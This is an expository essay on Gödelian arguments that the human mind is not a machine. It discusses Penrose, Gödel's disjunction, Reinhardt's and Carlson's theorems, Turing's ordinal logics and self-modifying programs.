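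The derivation alone does not show which assumption is false. One could, for example, deny that people can always tell what they believe. But according to Chalmers, Penrose's argument implicitly relies on all four assumptions, and they are inconsistent even without step 1. The contradiction in step 6 is therefore no reason to reject the supposition that the mathematician is F.

### Penrose's reply

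Penrose answers that trust in oneself is harmless if it covers only a restricted class of statements. He restricts it to what he calls P-sentences, each of which states that a particular Turing machine computation never halts. Gödel sentences are P-sentences, because each is true exactly when a search for its proof never halts.

Penrose imagines a reasoner that asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else. The reasoner can privately reflect that all its assertions are true, and no contradiction follows. The sentence N for this reasoner is not a P-sentence, so the reasoner never has to assert or deny it. The reasoner is not a machine, since no algorithm can list exactly the true P-sentences. Penrose compares limiting the reasoner's assertions to P-sentences with the way mathematicians avoid Russell's contradiction by reasoning about sets of sets but not about the set of all sets.

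The example shows that a reasoner can consistently trust itself about P-sentences, but not that this limited trust is enough for Penrose's argument. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern translates the argument into logical notation line by line. He uses "absolutely provable" for what an idealised human mind can prove by any method, as opposed to what a particular formal system proves. The argument requires that everything absolutely provable is true, and that once someone has proved a statement, they can also prove that it is absolutely provable. The logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that these two principles contradict each other if they apply to every sentence of a language that contains arithmetic and a predicate for absolute provability.

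Stern shows that restricting both principles to sentences of arithmetic, the obvious remedy, invalidates two steps in the argument, the step from F to F′ and the step from the mathematician's conclusion to the claim that F can reach it too. Penrose's narrower restriction to P-sentences has the same effect, because all P-sentences are sentences of arithmetic.

The reason is that "I am F" is a statement about human abilities as well as numbers. F′ can prove a P-sentence whenever F can prove that "I am F" implies it. To trust F′ even about P-sentences, the mathematician must therefore trust F's proofs of statements of the form "if I am F, then ...", which are not P-sentences. In step 5 she also assumes that F can prove a statement of this form. So trust restricted to P-sentences is too weak for the argument, and unrestricted trust leads to the contradiction Chalmers found.

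In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro similarly concludes that the usual restrictions either invalidate Penrose's reasoning or require further presuppositions. Penrose says that this argument is not his "real" Gödelian reason for rejecting computationalism.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in his 1951 Gibbs lecture. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or no proof the human mind can conceive will ever solve certain problems about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations, or both.

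Koellner (2018) reconstructs the derivation in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Suppose the first alternative is false. Then some formal system F proves exactly the mathematical statements that the human mind can prove. The mind proves only truths, so F is sound. By the first incompleteness theorem, F does not prove some true arithmetical sentence. F does not prove its negation either, because the negation is false. The mind can prove only what F proves, so it can neither prove nor refute the sentence, and the second alternative is true.

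Such a sentence is absolutely undecidable, meaning that people could neither prove nor disprove it however far they extended their mathematics by correct methods. This is much stronger than being undecidable in one system. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which covers sets of numbers as well as numbers, proves that PA is consistent. Second-order arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency either, but third-order arithmetic proves it, and so on.

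The disjunction is about a highly idealised mind. Koellner considers only what such a mind could prove in principle, without limits of time or memory. In his formal version, the mind knows every truth of elementary logic, although most of these contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. It also never proves anything false. The derivation needs this last idealisation, because a mind that could prove a contradiction might be a machine that proves every sentence and so leaves no problem undecided. Stern doubts that anyone can say anything interesting and coherent about absolute provability, and uses the notion only for the sake of argument.

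Gödel thought that each alternative was "very decidedly opposed to materialist philosophy". He argued that if the mind surpasses every machine, its workings apparently cannot be reduced to those of the brain, which seems to be a finite machine. He also argued that if some problems are absolutely unsolvable, mathematics is apparently not a human creation, because creators necessarily know all the properties of what they create.

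Neither inference is secure. Penrose accepts that the mind surpasses every machine, but he attributes this to uncomputable physics in the brain. Creators can also be ignorant about their creations. Conway invented the rules of the Game of Life but didn't know whether any pattern could grow without limit, so he offered a prize for the answer.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not claim to have proved either. The disjunction implies that if the idealised mind could settle every arithmetical question, it would not be a machine, so a proof of the second belief would also prove the first.

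Koellner uses the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, to show how hard it can be to judge whether a system is consistent. The logician Georg Kreisel showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to an arithmetical statement that Peano arithmetic (PA) can refute if it is false. PA with the hypothesis as an extra axiom is therefore consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. Judging whether this one system is consistent would require settling the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. An idealised mind might be able to do that, but assuming that it could judge every system correctly amounts to assuming that it is not a machine.

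### Benacerraf on knowing which machine one is

Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, asks what Lucas could legitimately conclude from Gödel's theorems. His reconstruction concerns a mathematician and a machine W, and makes three assumptions:

- The mathematician can prove that W's theorems include basic arithmetic.
- She can prove that W proves only statements that she can prove herself.
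- W can prove everything that she can prove.

Everything she can prove is true, and she can prove this too. By the second assumption, she can therefore prove that W is consistent. By the first, she can express this as the arithmetical sentence Con(W). By the third, W can also prove Con(W), so W is inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem. But W proves only what she can prove, so she is inconsistent too, which contradicts the premise that everything she can prove is true.

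Lucas would reject the third assumption and conclude that she can prove things W cannot. Benacerraf points out that Gödel's theorems rule out only the combination of all three. She may be W but have a program too complicated for her to prove one of the other two assumptions about it. Benacerraf remarks that if he is a Turing machine, his nature prevents him from obeying the injunction to know himself.

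It matters how W is presented to her. Suppose she receives a sealed box and learns that it contains a machine with exactly her mathematical abilities. She may be confident that the machine is consistent, but she cannot write down its Gödel sentence without knowing its program. Benacerraf notes that it may be impossible to discover a machine's program by watching its output, and that the problem is even worse if the machine is oneself.

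This result limits what people can prove about themselves, not what psychologists can learn by observation. One person to whom Benacerraf explained it was therefore wrong to conclude that psychology as we know it is impossible. Chalmers notes that a machine F could learn from perception that F is consistent without becoming inconsistent, because it would then be using more than F's resources. Brain scans might likewise give people good evidence of which program their brains run.

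In an appendix, Benacerraf admits that his own principles lead to a contradiction without any of the three assumptions about W. The contradiction follows, through a sentence much like N, from the principle that everything he can prove is true and natural assumptions about what he can prove. He hoped that some version of his principles would avoid the contradiction, and in the 1980s the American logician William Reinhardt studied a formal theory in which one does.

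### Reinhardt's and Carlson's theorems

Koellner calls this theory EAT. It contains Peano arithmetic, Tarski's rules for truth, and the symbol K, which means "it is absolutely provable that". The axioms for K are:

- K holds of every truth of elementary logic.
- If K(if A, then C) and K(A), then K(C).
- If K(A), then A.
- If K(A), then K(K(A)).

All the axioms of EAT are absolutely provable. In particular, the idealised mind knows that whatever it can prove is true. Chalmers found this kind of self-knowledge contradictory.

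EAT avoids the contradiction by limiting what its language can express. K attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, whereas the diagonal construction needs a predicate that applies to the sentence's code number. The truth predicate applies to code numbers, but only to those of sentences that do not contain that predicate. The language therefore has no sentence equivalent to the denial of its own absolute provability.

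Reinhardt showed that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. EAT also proves that if the mind can establish that a system is sound, the mind can prove something the system cannot. He then distinguished three versions of the claim that the mind is a machine. Here a machine "matches" the mind if it proves exactly what the mind can prove.

| Claim | Consistent with EAT? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine matches the mind. | yes | Reinhardt |
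| The mind knows that some machine matches it. | yes | Timothy Carlson (2000) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to match it. | no | Reinhardt |

The last two claims differ in whether the mind knows which machine it matches or only that it matches some machine. Suppose the mind knew that it matched machine 5,000. Since it knows that everything it can prove is true, it would know that machine 5,000 is sound and therefore consistent. It could then prove the machine's consistency sentence, which the machine itself cannot prove, so the two would not match. If the mind knows only that it matches some machine, it can infer that this machine is consistent, but it does not know which consistency sentence to assert.

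The mind cannot use a general mechanical test to identify the machine either. Cheng (2019) explains in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* that this follows from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can pick out, from all possible programs, exactly those that produce the same theorems as the mind.

If a claim is consistent with EAT, nobody can refute it from EAT's axioms, but its consistency is no evidence that it is true. According to Koellner, these axioms cover every assumption that Lucas and the early Penrose make explicit, and they grant the mind far greater powers than people have. A successful argument that the mind is not a machine would need further assumptions or a different framework.

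### Koellner's assessment of Penrose's argument

Penrose's second argument needs a framework other than EAT, because EAT's truth predicate does not apply to statements about truth. In the argument, the mathematician judges that everything F′ proves is true, and F′ can prove statements about truth and absolute provability.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, therefore uses a system called DTK, in which truth and absolute provability can both apply to sentences that mention them. Cheng describes DTK as the American logician Solomon Feferman's theory of determinate truth with added axioms for absolute provability. In Feferman's theory, the usual rules for truth hold only for determinate sentences, which exclude paradoxical ones such as "this sentence is false".

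DTK is consistent and proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument is invalid in it. Koellner also shows that DTK can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind surpasses every machine, or the claim that some problems are absolutely undecidable. These results still hold with stronger principles for absolute provability, and he gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

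Stern constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy yields the conclusion that the mind is not a machine, but he considers the argument implausible because it relies on a pathological feature of the theory.

The philosopher Hao Wang recorded Gödel's remark that if someone could clear up the paradoxes about notions such as provability, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine." DTK avoids the paradoxes but provides no such proof.

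In a passage that Cheng quotes, Koellner suggests that the two alternatives in Gödel's disjunction are probably absolutely undecidable. Absolute undecidability is much harder to establish than undecidability in DTK, because new axioms can settle questions that old ones leave open, as those of second-order arithmetic settle the consistency of PA. Koellner also allows that there may be nothing to decide, because the alternatives may have no definite meaning.

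### Machines that have their own program

These theorems allow a machine to have a complete description of itself. A mathematician who was a machine could have a printout of her program on her desk, but she could not prove both that the program matches her own mathematical abilities and that everything it proves is true. Gödel likewise told Wang, in a remark Koellner quotes, that if a computer were equivalent to human mathematical intuition, people would either not know its exact specification or not know that it works correctly.

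Both cases are possible. Carlson's theorem shows that a machine can know that it is a machine and that everything it knows is true, without knowing which machine it is. The second case arises if "know" means "prove in Peano arithmetic (PA)". This knower can state its own axioms and rules, and can prove that it knows exactly what follows from them. But it cannot know that everything it knows is true, because it would then know that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent.

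A knower of the kind in Carlson's theorem is a machine, yet for every system that it can prove to be sound, it can prove a truth that the system cannot. So even if people can always do this too, they may still be machines. Gödel saw this possibility in 1951. He said that if the mind were a machine that could not fully understand its own functioning, this inability would wrongly appear to it as "boundlessness or inexhaustibility".

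## Machines that add the missing truth and continue

A mechanist who adds a machine's Gödel sentence to its axioms gets a machine with a new Gödel sentence. But the mechanist can also program the machine to add each new sentence itself. Lucas anticipated this reply and argued that a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever still misses one. He is right, but this distinguishes the machine from a person only if the person would do better.

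### The sequence of extended systems

Let T(0) be Peano arithmetic (PA). PA proves that its Gödel sentence is equivalent to its consistency statement, Con(PA), so adding either to PA has the same effect, but consistency statements are easier to follow.

| System | Axioms | A truth it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| T(0) | PA | Con(T(0)) |
| T(1) | T(0) and Con(T(0)) | Con(T(1)) |
| T(2) | T(1) and Con(T(1)) | Con(T(2)) |
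| ... | ... | ... |
| T(ω) | the axioms of T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on | Con(T(ω)) |
| T(ω+1) | T(ω) and Con(T(ω)) | Con(T(ω+1)) |

A short program can produce all the finite stages:

1. Start with a description of PA's axioms.
2. Write the statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms described.
3. Add this statement to the description.
4. Go back to step 2.

The axioms of T(ω) are PA's axioms and every statement that this program ever adds. T(ω) is still a formal system, because a machine can check whether a sentence is one of the added axioms by running the program until the statements it adds become longer than the sentence.

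If PA's axioms are true, so are all the additions. T(0) is then sound and therefore consistent, which makes Con(T(0)) true and T(1) sound, and so on. T(ω) is sound too, because any proof uses only finitely many axioms, all of which belong to some finite stage.

For the same reason, T(ω) cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose it did, and the proof used only axioms of T(1,000). T(1,000) is part of T(ω), so if T(ω) is consistent, T(1,000) is too. T(1,000) would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. So the program adds a new consistency statement every time it repeats step 3, but it never adds Con(T(ω)).

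Lucas calls an instruction to keep adding Gödel sentences a "Gödelizing operator", and says the mind can always produce the Gödel sentence of a machine that contains such an operator. The mechanist can add that sentence too, which gives T(ω+1), and restart the program from there.

### Ordinals and their labels

In his Princeton doctoral dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938, published 1939), Turing asked whether a sequence like this could eventually solve every problem. The finite numbers can label only the first infinitely many stages, so he used ordinals for the rest. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and after all of those comes ω+ω.

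Ordinals measure the lengths of orders in which you can't keep moving backwards forever. For example, we can put all the even numbers before all the odd ones: 0, 2, 4, ..., 1, 3, 5, .... The number 1 is at position ω, because it comes directly after the infinitely many even numbers, and 3 is at position ω+1. The whole order has length ω+ω. An ordinal is computable if it is the length of some such order in which a program can determine which of any two numbers comes first.

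A machine also needs a finite label for each ordinal. *Truth and Turing*, a short paper on Turing's dissertation and later theories of truth, describes the labels that logicians now use, which come from the American logician Stephen Kleene:

- 0 is a label for the ordinal 0.
- If a is a label for an ordinal, suc(a) is a label for the next ordinal.
- If a program e prints an endless series of labels for larger and larger ordinals, each built on the one before, lim(e) is a label for the first ordinal after all of them.

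Every label is a whole number, because suc and lim are arithmetical operations and a program has a code number. A machine can work out a system's axioms from its label. For suc(a), it adds a consistency statement to the system for a. For lim(e), it runs e and combines the axioms of all the systems whose labels e prints. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines an ordinal logic as any uniform, effective method of this kind for assigning formal systems to representations of ordinals.

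One ordinal can have many labels. For example, a program that prints labels for 0, 1, 2, ... and another that prints labels for 0, 2, 4, ... give different labels for ω. A machine can also apply the method to a number that looks like a label but isn't one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* describes a program e whose first output is suc(lim(e)), the would-be label for the stage after its own limit. The system for lim(e) then includes the system for suc(lim(e)), whose axioms include the consistency of the system for lim(e). So the system for lim(e) proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

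### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing proved that if a true statement has the form "every number has property P", and a machine can check P for any given number, then some label for ω+1 gives a system that proves the statement. Goldbach's conjecture has this form, so if it is true, it has a proof at stage ω+1, just one stage after the first infinite one.

The proof uses a false label like the one above. Let S be the statement that every number has P. On the input n, the program e does the following:

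1. Check P for every number from 0 to n.
2. If they all have it, print the ordinary label for n.
3. If one of them does not, print suc(lim(e)).

The program can use its own code number in step 3, just as other programs can print their own text. If S is true, e prints labels for 0, 1, 2 and so on without ever reaching step 3, so lim(e) is a genuine label for ω and suc(lim(e)) is one for ω+1. If S is false, e eventually prints suc(lim(e)), which makes the system for lim(e) inconsistent.

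PA proves that if S is false, the system for lim(e) is inconsistent. The system for suc(lim(e)) includes PA and an axiom stating that the system for lim(e) is consistent, so it proves S.

This inference works equally well for false statements:

| Statement | What e prints | Is suc(lim(e)) a genuine label? | Does its system prove the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² + n is always even | labels for 0, 1, 2, ... | yes | yes |
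| n² + n + 41 is always prime | labels for 0 to 39, then suc(lim(e)) | no | yes |
| Goldbach's conjecture | labels for 0, 1, 2, ... unless it finds a counterexample | only if the conjecture is true | yes |

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The corresponding system is inconsistent, so it proves everything, including the false claim that the formula always gives a prime.

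Turing's theorem does not provide a method for deciding which statements are true. Anyone can construct the number suc(lim(e)) for Goldbach's conjecture, and the system it labels proves the conjecture. But we can trust the proof only if we know that the label is genuine, and to know that, we must already know that the conjecture is true. *Truth and Turing* calls the theorem's apparent insight into mathematical knowledge "illusory".

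The long series of consistency statements does not contribute to the proof of S either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to get the same effect from PA and one consistency statement. Suppose a program lists PA's axioms while checking P for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and adds "0 = 1" to the axioms if it finds a counterexample. If S is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. But the statement that the program's axioms are consistent implies S, because a counterexample would make them inconsistent. Turing had to go to ω+1 only because ω is the first stage that allows an unusual description of the axioms.

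Turing hoped to prove a similar theorem for statements of the form "for every number x there is a number y such that ...", such as the conjecture that above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. The systems he used cannot prove all the truths of this form. In 1962 Feferman succeeded by adding a stronger axiom, called uniform reflection, at each stage. Under this axiom, if the system proves that a number has any property expressible in its language, then the number has that property. Every truth of arithmetic then has a proof at some genuine label. But finding a suitable label and recognising that it is genuine is at least as hard as recognising the truth itself.

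One might try to exclude Turing's trick by fixing a single label for each ordinal in advance. Aaronson (2011), in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, asks whether some system of labels would then leave a true statement unproved, however far the labels extended. The answer depends on the labels. Feferman showed that some choices still lead to a proof of every true statement of the form "every number has P", and he and the American logician Clifford Spector showed that others do not.

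### The Church–Kleene obstacle

An algorithm cannot supply such a choice of labels either. Church and Kleene showed that any algorithm that prints genuine labels for all the computable ordinals also prints false ones.

Suppose an algorithm could list a label for every computable ordinal. Each label would correspond to an order that a program can describe. Another program could go through the list, put these orders end to end, and add one more item after them. The resulting order would be longer than any on the list. But a program describes it, so its length is a computable ordinal, and the list should have included a label for it.

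As with Cantor's diagonal argument, finding the missing item is mechanical once someone specifies the list, and adding it produces a new list that misses something else. A program might have labels for ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, but none for the first ordinal after all of these, called ε₀. (Gentzen's consistency proof for PA uses the ordinals below ε₀.) A better program can label ε₀, but it will have no label for some later ordinal.

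Recognising genuine labels is harder than solving the halting problem. In his work on ordinals, Turing introduced the oracle machine, a Turing machine that can receive answers it could not compute itself. Even if an oracle answered every question about whether ordinary programs halt, the machine could not always determine whether a number is a genuine label.

### Good and Webb on programming the improvement

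Lucas claims that he can improve on any machine the mechanist presents. The British statistician I. J. Good objected in the 1960s that Lucas must prove that he himself can always do this, and that someone could use such a proof to design a machine that could always do it too. In 1980 the American philosopher Judson Webb turned the objection into a dilemma. If a method for refuting machines is explicit enough for Lucas to be sure that it works, a machine can follow it. If the method is less explicit than that, it cannot show that the person using it is not a machine.

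The explicit part of Lucas's method is easy to program. Let D be a program that takes a description of any formal system F and writes Con(F), the formal statement that F is consistent. Whenever F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, D writes a truth that F cannot prove. If having this ability showed that something is not a machine, D would not be a machine. Webb draws the same absurd consequence, that "certain machines cannot be modelled by any machine".

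D improves on every consistent system it receives, but it writes a false statement when given an inconsistent one. Good and Webb need only show that a machine can improve on other machines, even if something could improve on D in turn. D cannot tell which systems are consistent, but nobody has shown that Lucas can tell in general either.

Lucas accepts that each individual refutation is mechanical, but he argues that people can have "well-grounded confidence" in the general claim without a proof that would satisfy a mechanist. He compares the mechanist to a finitist who rejects mathematical induction. If the finitist accepts that 0 has a certain property and that if any number has it, so does the next, he can derive that 1 has the property, then 2, then 3, but not that every number has it. Lucas would confidently say that every number has the property, although he could only offer the finitist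 a refutation of each particular denial.

The comparison shows that a justified generalisation can go beyond the methods that establish its instances. But it does not go beyond all machines, since mathematical induction is among PA's axioms and a machine can list PA's theorems. In the extended systems, which are an even closer parallel, each finite stage proves that the stages before it are consistent, but no finite stage proves that all of them are. T(ω+1) does prove this, and it is a formal system whose theorems a machine can list.

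Lucas also complains that some mechanists will accept that people have an ability only if someone can write a program for it. He likens them to phenomenalists, who refuse to believe in unobserved objects unless someone observes one, and calls their position "invulnerable but unconvincing". This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the lack of a program as proof that people lack the ability. Many people can ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules they follow. But this doesn't show that no program could ride one, and Lucas's conclusion about refuting machines has the same weakness.

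### Whether people run out of labels

By the Church–Kleene theorem, no algorithm can produce labels for all the computable ordinals. Hofstadter suggests that people may also eventually fail to think of a new label. They would then be unable to show that they differ from some sufficiently advanced machine.

Lucas replies that this begs the question, because Hofstadter assumes that minds have the same limitations as machines. Gödel rejected mechanism partly because he believed that people can go on inventing definitions of ordinals and stronger axioms for set theory. Lucas also points out that Turing thought it took intuition to recognise that a formula is a label for an ordinal. Turing wanted it to be clear where a proof used intuition, and he wanted proofs to use as little of it as possible. But Lucas acknowledges that Turing did not conclude that minds are not machines.

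Lucas is right that the Church–Kleene theorem does not prove that people will run out of labels. But nobody has proved that they won't, and their past success is weak evidence that they won't. Mathematicians have defined only finitely many labels so far, and a single machine could have labels for the largest ordinal they have reached and for many larger ones. Hofstadter needs only the possibility that people have a limit, because Lucas claims to have shown that people differ from every machine.

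Lucas also replies that Hofstadter misunderstands the contest, because it is the mechanist who has to devise new limit stages. The mind only has to go one step further than the machine presented, which Lucas calls "always an easy, unproblematic step". If the mechanist proposes T(ω), for example, Lucas answers with Con(T(ω)), so he never needs a complete system of labels.

This reply refutes the claim that Lucas must be able to name every ordinal, but the next step is not always easy. Suppose the mechanist proposes the system for lim(e), where e is Turing's program for Goldbach's conjecture. This system has exactly the axioms of T(ω) and is consistent if the conjecture is true, but it is inconsistent if the conjecture is false. Lucas can write down its consistency statement immediately, but so can D. To know that the statement is true, Lucas would have to know that Goldbach's conjecture is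 true.

The system is an artificial example that nobody would propose as a model of a mind, but its program is only a few lines long and its one uncertainty is easy to locate. By contrast, Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, argues that a program equivalent to a human mind would be so intricate that people could never legitimately claim to know it was consistent. Hofstadter's difficulty therefore affects Lucas too, because even if he doesn't have to invent labels, he has to recognise whether the mechanist's label is genuine.

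Lucas has shown that programming a consistent machine to add Gödel sentences cannot make it complete, however many stages the program goes through. This would refute mechanism if people could complete arithmetic, or could at least recognise every genuine label, but he has not shown that they can do either. Good and Webb have shown that machines can also produce the missing truths, but this does not settle whether people are machines.

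### Ammon's creative systems

Ammon (2016) argues in *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes* that the step from a system to a stronger one cannot be formalised in general, although each particular step can. He considers productive sets. A set is productive if there is a computable function ψ that, given any program that prints only members of the set, finds a member the program does not print.

One of his examples is the set of programs that give an output for every input. Suppose a program lists some of these. We can write a new program that takes a number n, runs the nth program on the list with input n, and adds 1 to its output. The new program also gives an output for every input, but its output for input n differs from the nth program's, so it is not on the list. In this case, ψ is the mechanical procedure for writing the new program.

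Ammon's rule is to apply ψ to any suitable program that exists. No program that prints only members of the set can print all the results of this rule, because applying ψ to that program would give a member it does not print. Ammon says a person can apply the rule to any program that is physically present. He calls anything that can do this a creative system and concludes that no Turing machine can produce its output.

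But Ammon himself says that a computer with a camera could perceive the program and start a calculation. The computer could then find the program's number and apply ψ to it. Both steps are mechanical, so the rule is a fixed program that receives inputs. A program can follow the rule even though no program can print exactly the right list of all its results.

His proof that no Turing machine matches a creative system supposes that one does. The creative system perceives this machine, applies ψ to it, and produces something that the machine does not print. This requires the creative system to encounter that machine. If a creative system has seen only three programs and produced three results, a simple program can print them.

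Being able to depart from any description one is shown is also not evidence of being more than a machine. If someone types a prediction of the next output into a trivial program that reads a 0 or a 1 and prints the other digit, the output will always differ from the prediction. Yet anyone who knows the program's input can predict its output.

Ammon explains the supposed limitation of machines by claiming that a program cannot refer to itself as a whole. But Turing's program e does refer to itself, since it prints a label that contains its own code number. A program can also apply ψ to its own code number and print the result. If a program always gives an output and prints only members of the set, ψ finds something that the program does not print. A program that prints ψ's result for its own code number therefore cannot have this property, so ψ is no longer reliable for it.

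Ammon's other main theorem is about what he calls an observing system, a copy of a formal system F with an added symbol that stands for F. He claims that if F is consistent, the observing system can prove F's Gödel sentence G. But he shows only that the observing system proves "if F is consistent, then G". Putnam's objection to Lucas applies here too, because naming F does not supply the missing premise that F is consistent.

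To prove G, the observing system would need Con(F) as an additional axiom. D allows a machine to add this axiom for any F, and the program for the finite stages does so repeatedly. The general construction is therefore formalisable.

Ammon also argues that a formal proof of Gödel's theorem cannot apply to the system in which someone carries it out. He quotes the American logician Martin Davis, who had explained that PA can prove the theorem for all suitable formal systems at once, including PA itself, although PA cannot prove its own consistency. In 1993 Ammon reported that his computer program, SHUNYATA, had generated a proof of Gödel's theorem in this general form.

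To support the idea that minds outgrow every machine, Ammon quotes Gödel, who criticized Turing for overlooking that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". Gödel suggested that the number of the mind's distinguishable states might grow towards infinity. Ammon adds that his rule could produce programs with more and more states. But a Turing machine with a fixed, finite table of instructions can write ever larger programs on its tape and run them, so this kind of growth requires nothing more than a machine.

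## Programs that rewrite their own rules

A machine that keeps adding consistency statements changes its rules in only one way. A rule-shifting algorithm gives the mechanist a stronger reply because it can replace any of its axioms, concepts or code while it runs. If people step outside a system by changing their rules, such an algorithm seems able to do the same.

### Minds and machines that develop

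In a 1939 lecture quoted by Sieg, Gödel already claimed that no machine would ever replace the human mind, even for deciding whether a formula of logic is a tautology. He relied on Church and Turing's proof that no machine can decide this for every formula, but his claim also assumes that people can.

Ammon quotes Gödel's remark that the mind is constantly developing, which comes from a 1972 note accusing Turing of trying to show that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. Gödel meant that people come to understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and keep acquiring new ones. His main example was the axioms of infinity in set theory, which state that sets of various enormous sizes exist and which mathematicians have repeatedly strengthened. He admitted that nobody could yet describe this process as a well-defined procedure.

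Sieg explains in Studia Semiotyczne that Gödel's accusation rests on a mistake about Turing's 1936 paper. Turing analysed what people can calculate by following fixed rules, but did not claim that all thinking works this way.

Turing expected intelligent machines to change as they learned. At the end of his 1950 paper, he proposes writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He acknowledges that this seems paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to specify how it will react whatever happens to it, and so should not change. He answers that the rules that change during learning are less basic ones, with only "an ephemeral validity", and suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Legislators can change ordinary laws while the Constitution stays the same, although the Constitution also contains rules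 for its own amendment.

Yee's *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing* uses learning machines to answer Lucas and Penrose. A formal system receives no input and always has the same theorems, whereas a Turing machine can take in information and reprogram itself. Suppose a formal system F accurately describes a person on Monday, and that on Tuesday someone explains F's symbols to her, which lets her work out F's Gödel sentence. F may still have been an accurate description on Monday. Yee compares Lucas to a man who claims no photograph can capture his appearance, because any photograph you hand him fails to show him holding it.

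Putnam's objection still applies, because explaining what F's symbols mean does not show that F is consistent. Lucas could try to answer Yee by finding a larger system that includes all the machine's future changes. Whether such a system exists depends on what causes those changes.

### One fixed program for the whole history

Suppose that at every stage a machine computes its next code and data from its present code and data. Then a single program that never changes can reproduce the machine's whole history. The proof uses a universal Turing machine, which can run any program when given a description of it. Let R be the following program for a universal machine:

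1. Store the original machine's initial code and data.
2. Run the stored code, with the stored code and data as its input.
3. Replace the stored code and data with the result.
4. Go back to step 2.

R starts with the same code and data as the original machine. If the two match at one stage, they also match at the next, because both run the same code on the same input. By induction, they match at every stage. If the original machine gets stuck in an endless computation, so does R.

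For example, let A, B and C be three short programs. A adds 1 to a number, and replaces itself with B when the result is 3. B doubles the number, and replaces itself with C when the result is more than 10. C subtracts 5 and never replaces itself.

| Round | Stored code | Number before | Number after | Code stored next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 2 | A |
| 2 | A | 2 | 3 | B |
| 3 | B | 3 | 6 | B |
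| 4 | B | 6 | 12 | C |
| 5 | C | 12 | 7 | C |

By round 5 the machine has discarded its original rules for changing the number and for changing itself. R has followed the same four steps throughout, none of which mentions adding, doubling or subtracting. Here A contains the text of B, and B contains the text of C, but a program could also compute its new code from data it has collected.

The proof does not depend on a particular programming language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the thesis lets us replace the informal claim that an effective method exists with a formal claim about computability. So if the machine changes by any effective method, R can carry out the changes.

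The "Basic Self-Editing Principle" in Arvanitakis's *Recursion, Evolution and Conscious Self* (2020) implies that a program can make any change to itself that an outside algorithm could make to it. Self-editing programs and fixed programs can therefore produce the same histories.

Lucas was therefore right that a machine that changes its rules by definite rules is still a single machine. If everything it prints is true, some formal system contains all its output, and that system has a Gödel sentence. But R is fixed only as a procedure. Like the surveying robot that switched from flat to curved geometry, it does not contain a fixed theory of the world.

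The proof assumes more than that the mind resembles some Turing machine at each moment. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, attributes to Turing a "multi-machine picture" in which a developing mind is equivalent to different Turing machines at different stages. Turing wrote to the mathematician Max Newman in about 1940 that choosing a suitable machine takes intuition. Copeland asks whether an idealised community of mathematicians would produce its new methods in a computable sequence.

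Any finite part of such a sequence is computable, because a program can contain a list of the methods, but the infinite sequence might not be. In 1936 Turing described an uncomputable sequence of 0s and 1s that records whether each machine goes on printing digits forever. He thought it possible that people could calculate any given number of these digits, but would need an essentially new method from time to time. If so, R could not reproduce human mathematics, even if every mathematician worked like a machine at every moment.

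Gödel's developing mind would have to be like this to surpass every machine. Computable processes can also produce new methods without end, so the fact that people keep inventing them is not evidence that the mind is like this. Copeland leaves the question open.

### The level that does not change

Programs in the language LISP can rewrite their own text while they run. In a passage reproduced in Rutgers University's *Lecture 6 Quotes*, Hofstadter points out that such a program can be described at two levels. At the level of LISP, the program changes itself. At the lower level, the only program running is the interpreter, which reads and carries out each LISP instruction, and the LISP program is data that the interpreter alters.

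The systems theorist George Kampis, in *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment*, imagines a more powerful language in which a program could also change its interpreter, and then the operating system. Eventually the changes would reach the processor, which carries out its basic instructions as its manufacturer built it to. Kampis concludes that a program can modify itself only partially, because something has to stay fixed for it to run.

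A computer that controlled a factory could build itself a new processor with different basic instructions, so the processor is not an absolute limit. But the factory and both processors would obey the same laws of physics. If a program could compute the effects of those laws, R could reproduce the change of processor as well.

Kampis compares self-modifying programs to Nomic, a game that the philosopher Peter Suber invented, in which a move is a proposal to change the rules. Suber supplies 29 initial rules, some harder to change than others. The players vote on each proposal, and they can also change the rules for voting and winning. Kampis notes that the players could introduce a board, dice and the rules of Monopoly, then repeal everything else, including the rules that allowed them to change the rules.

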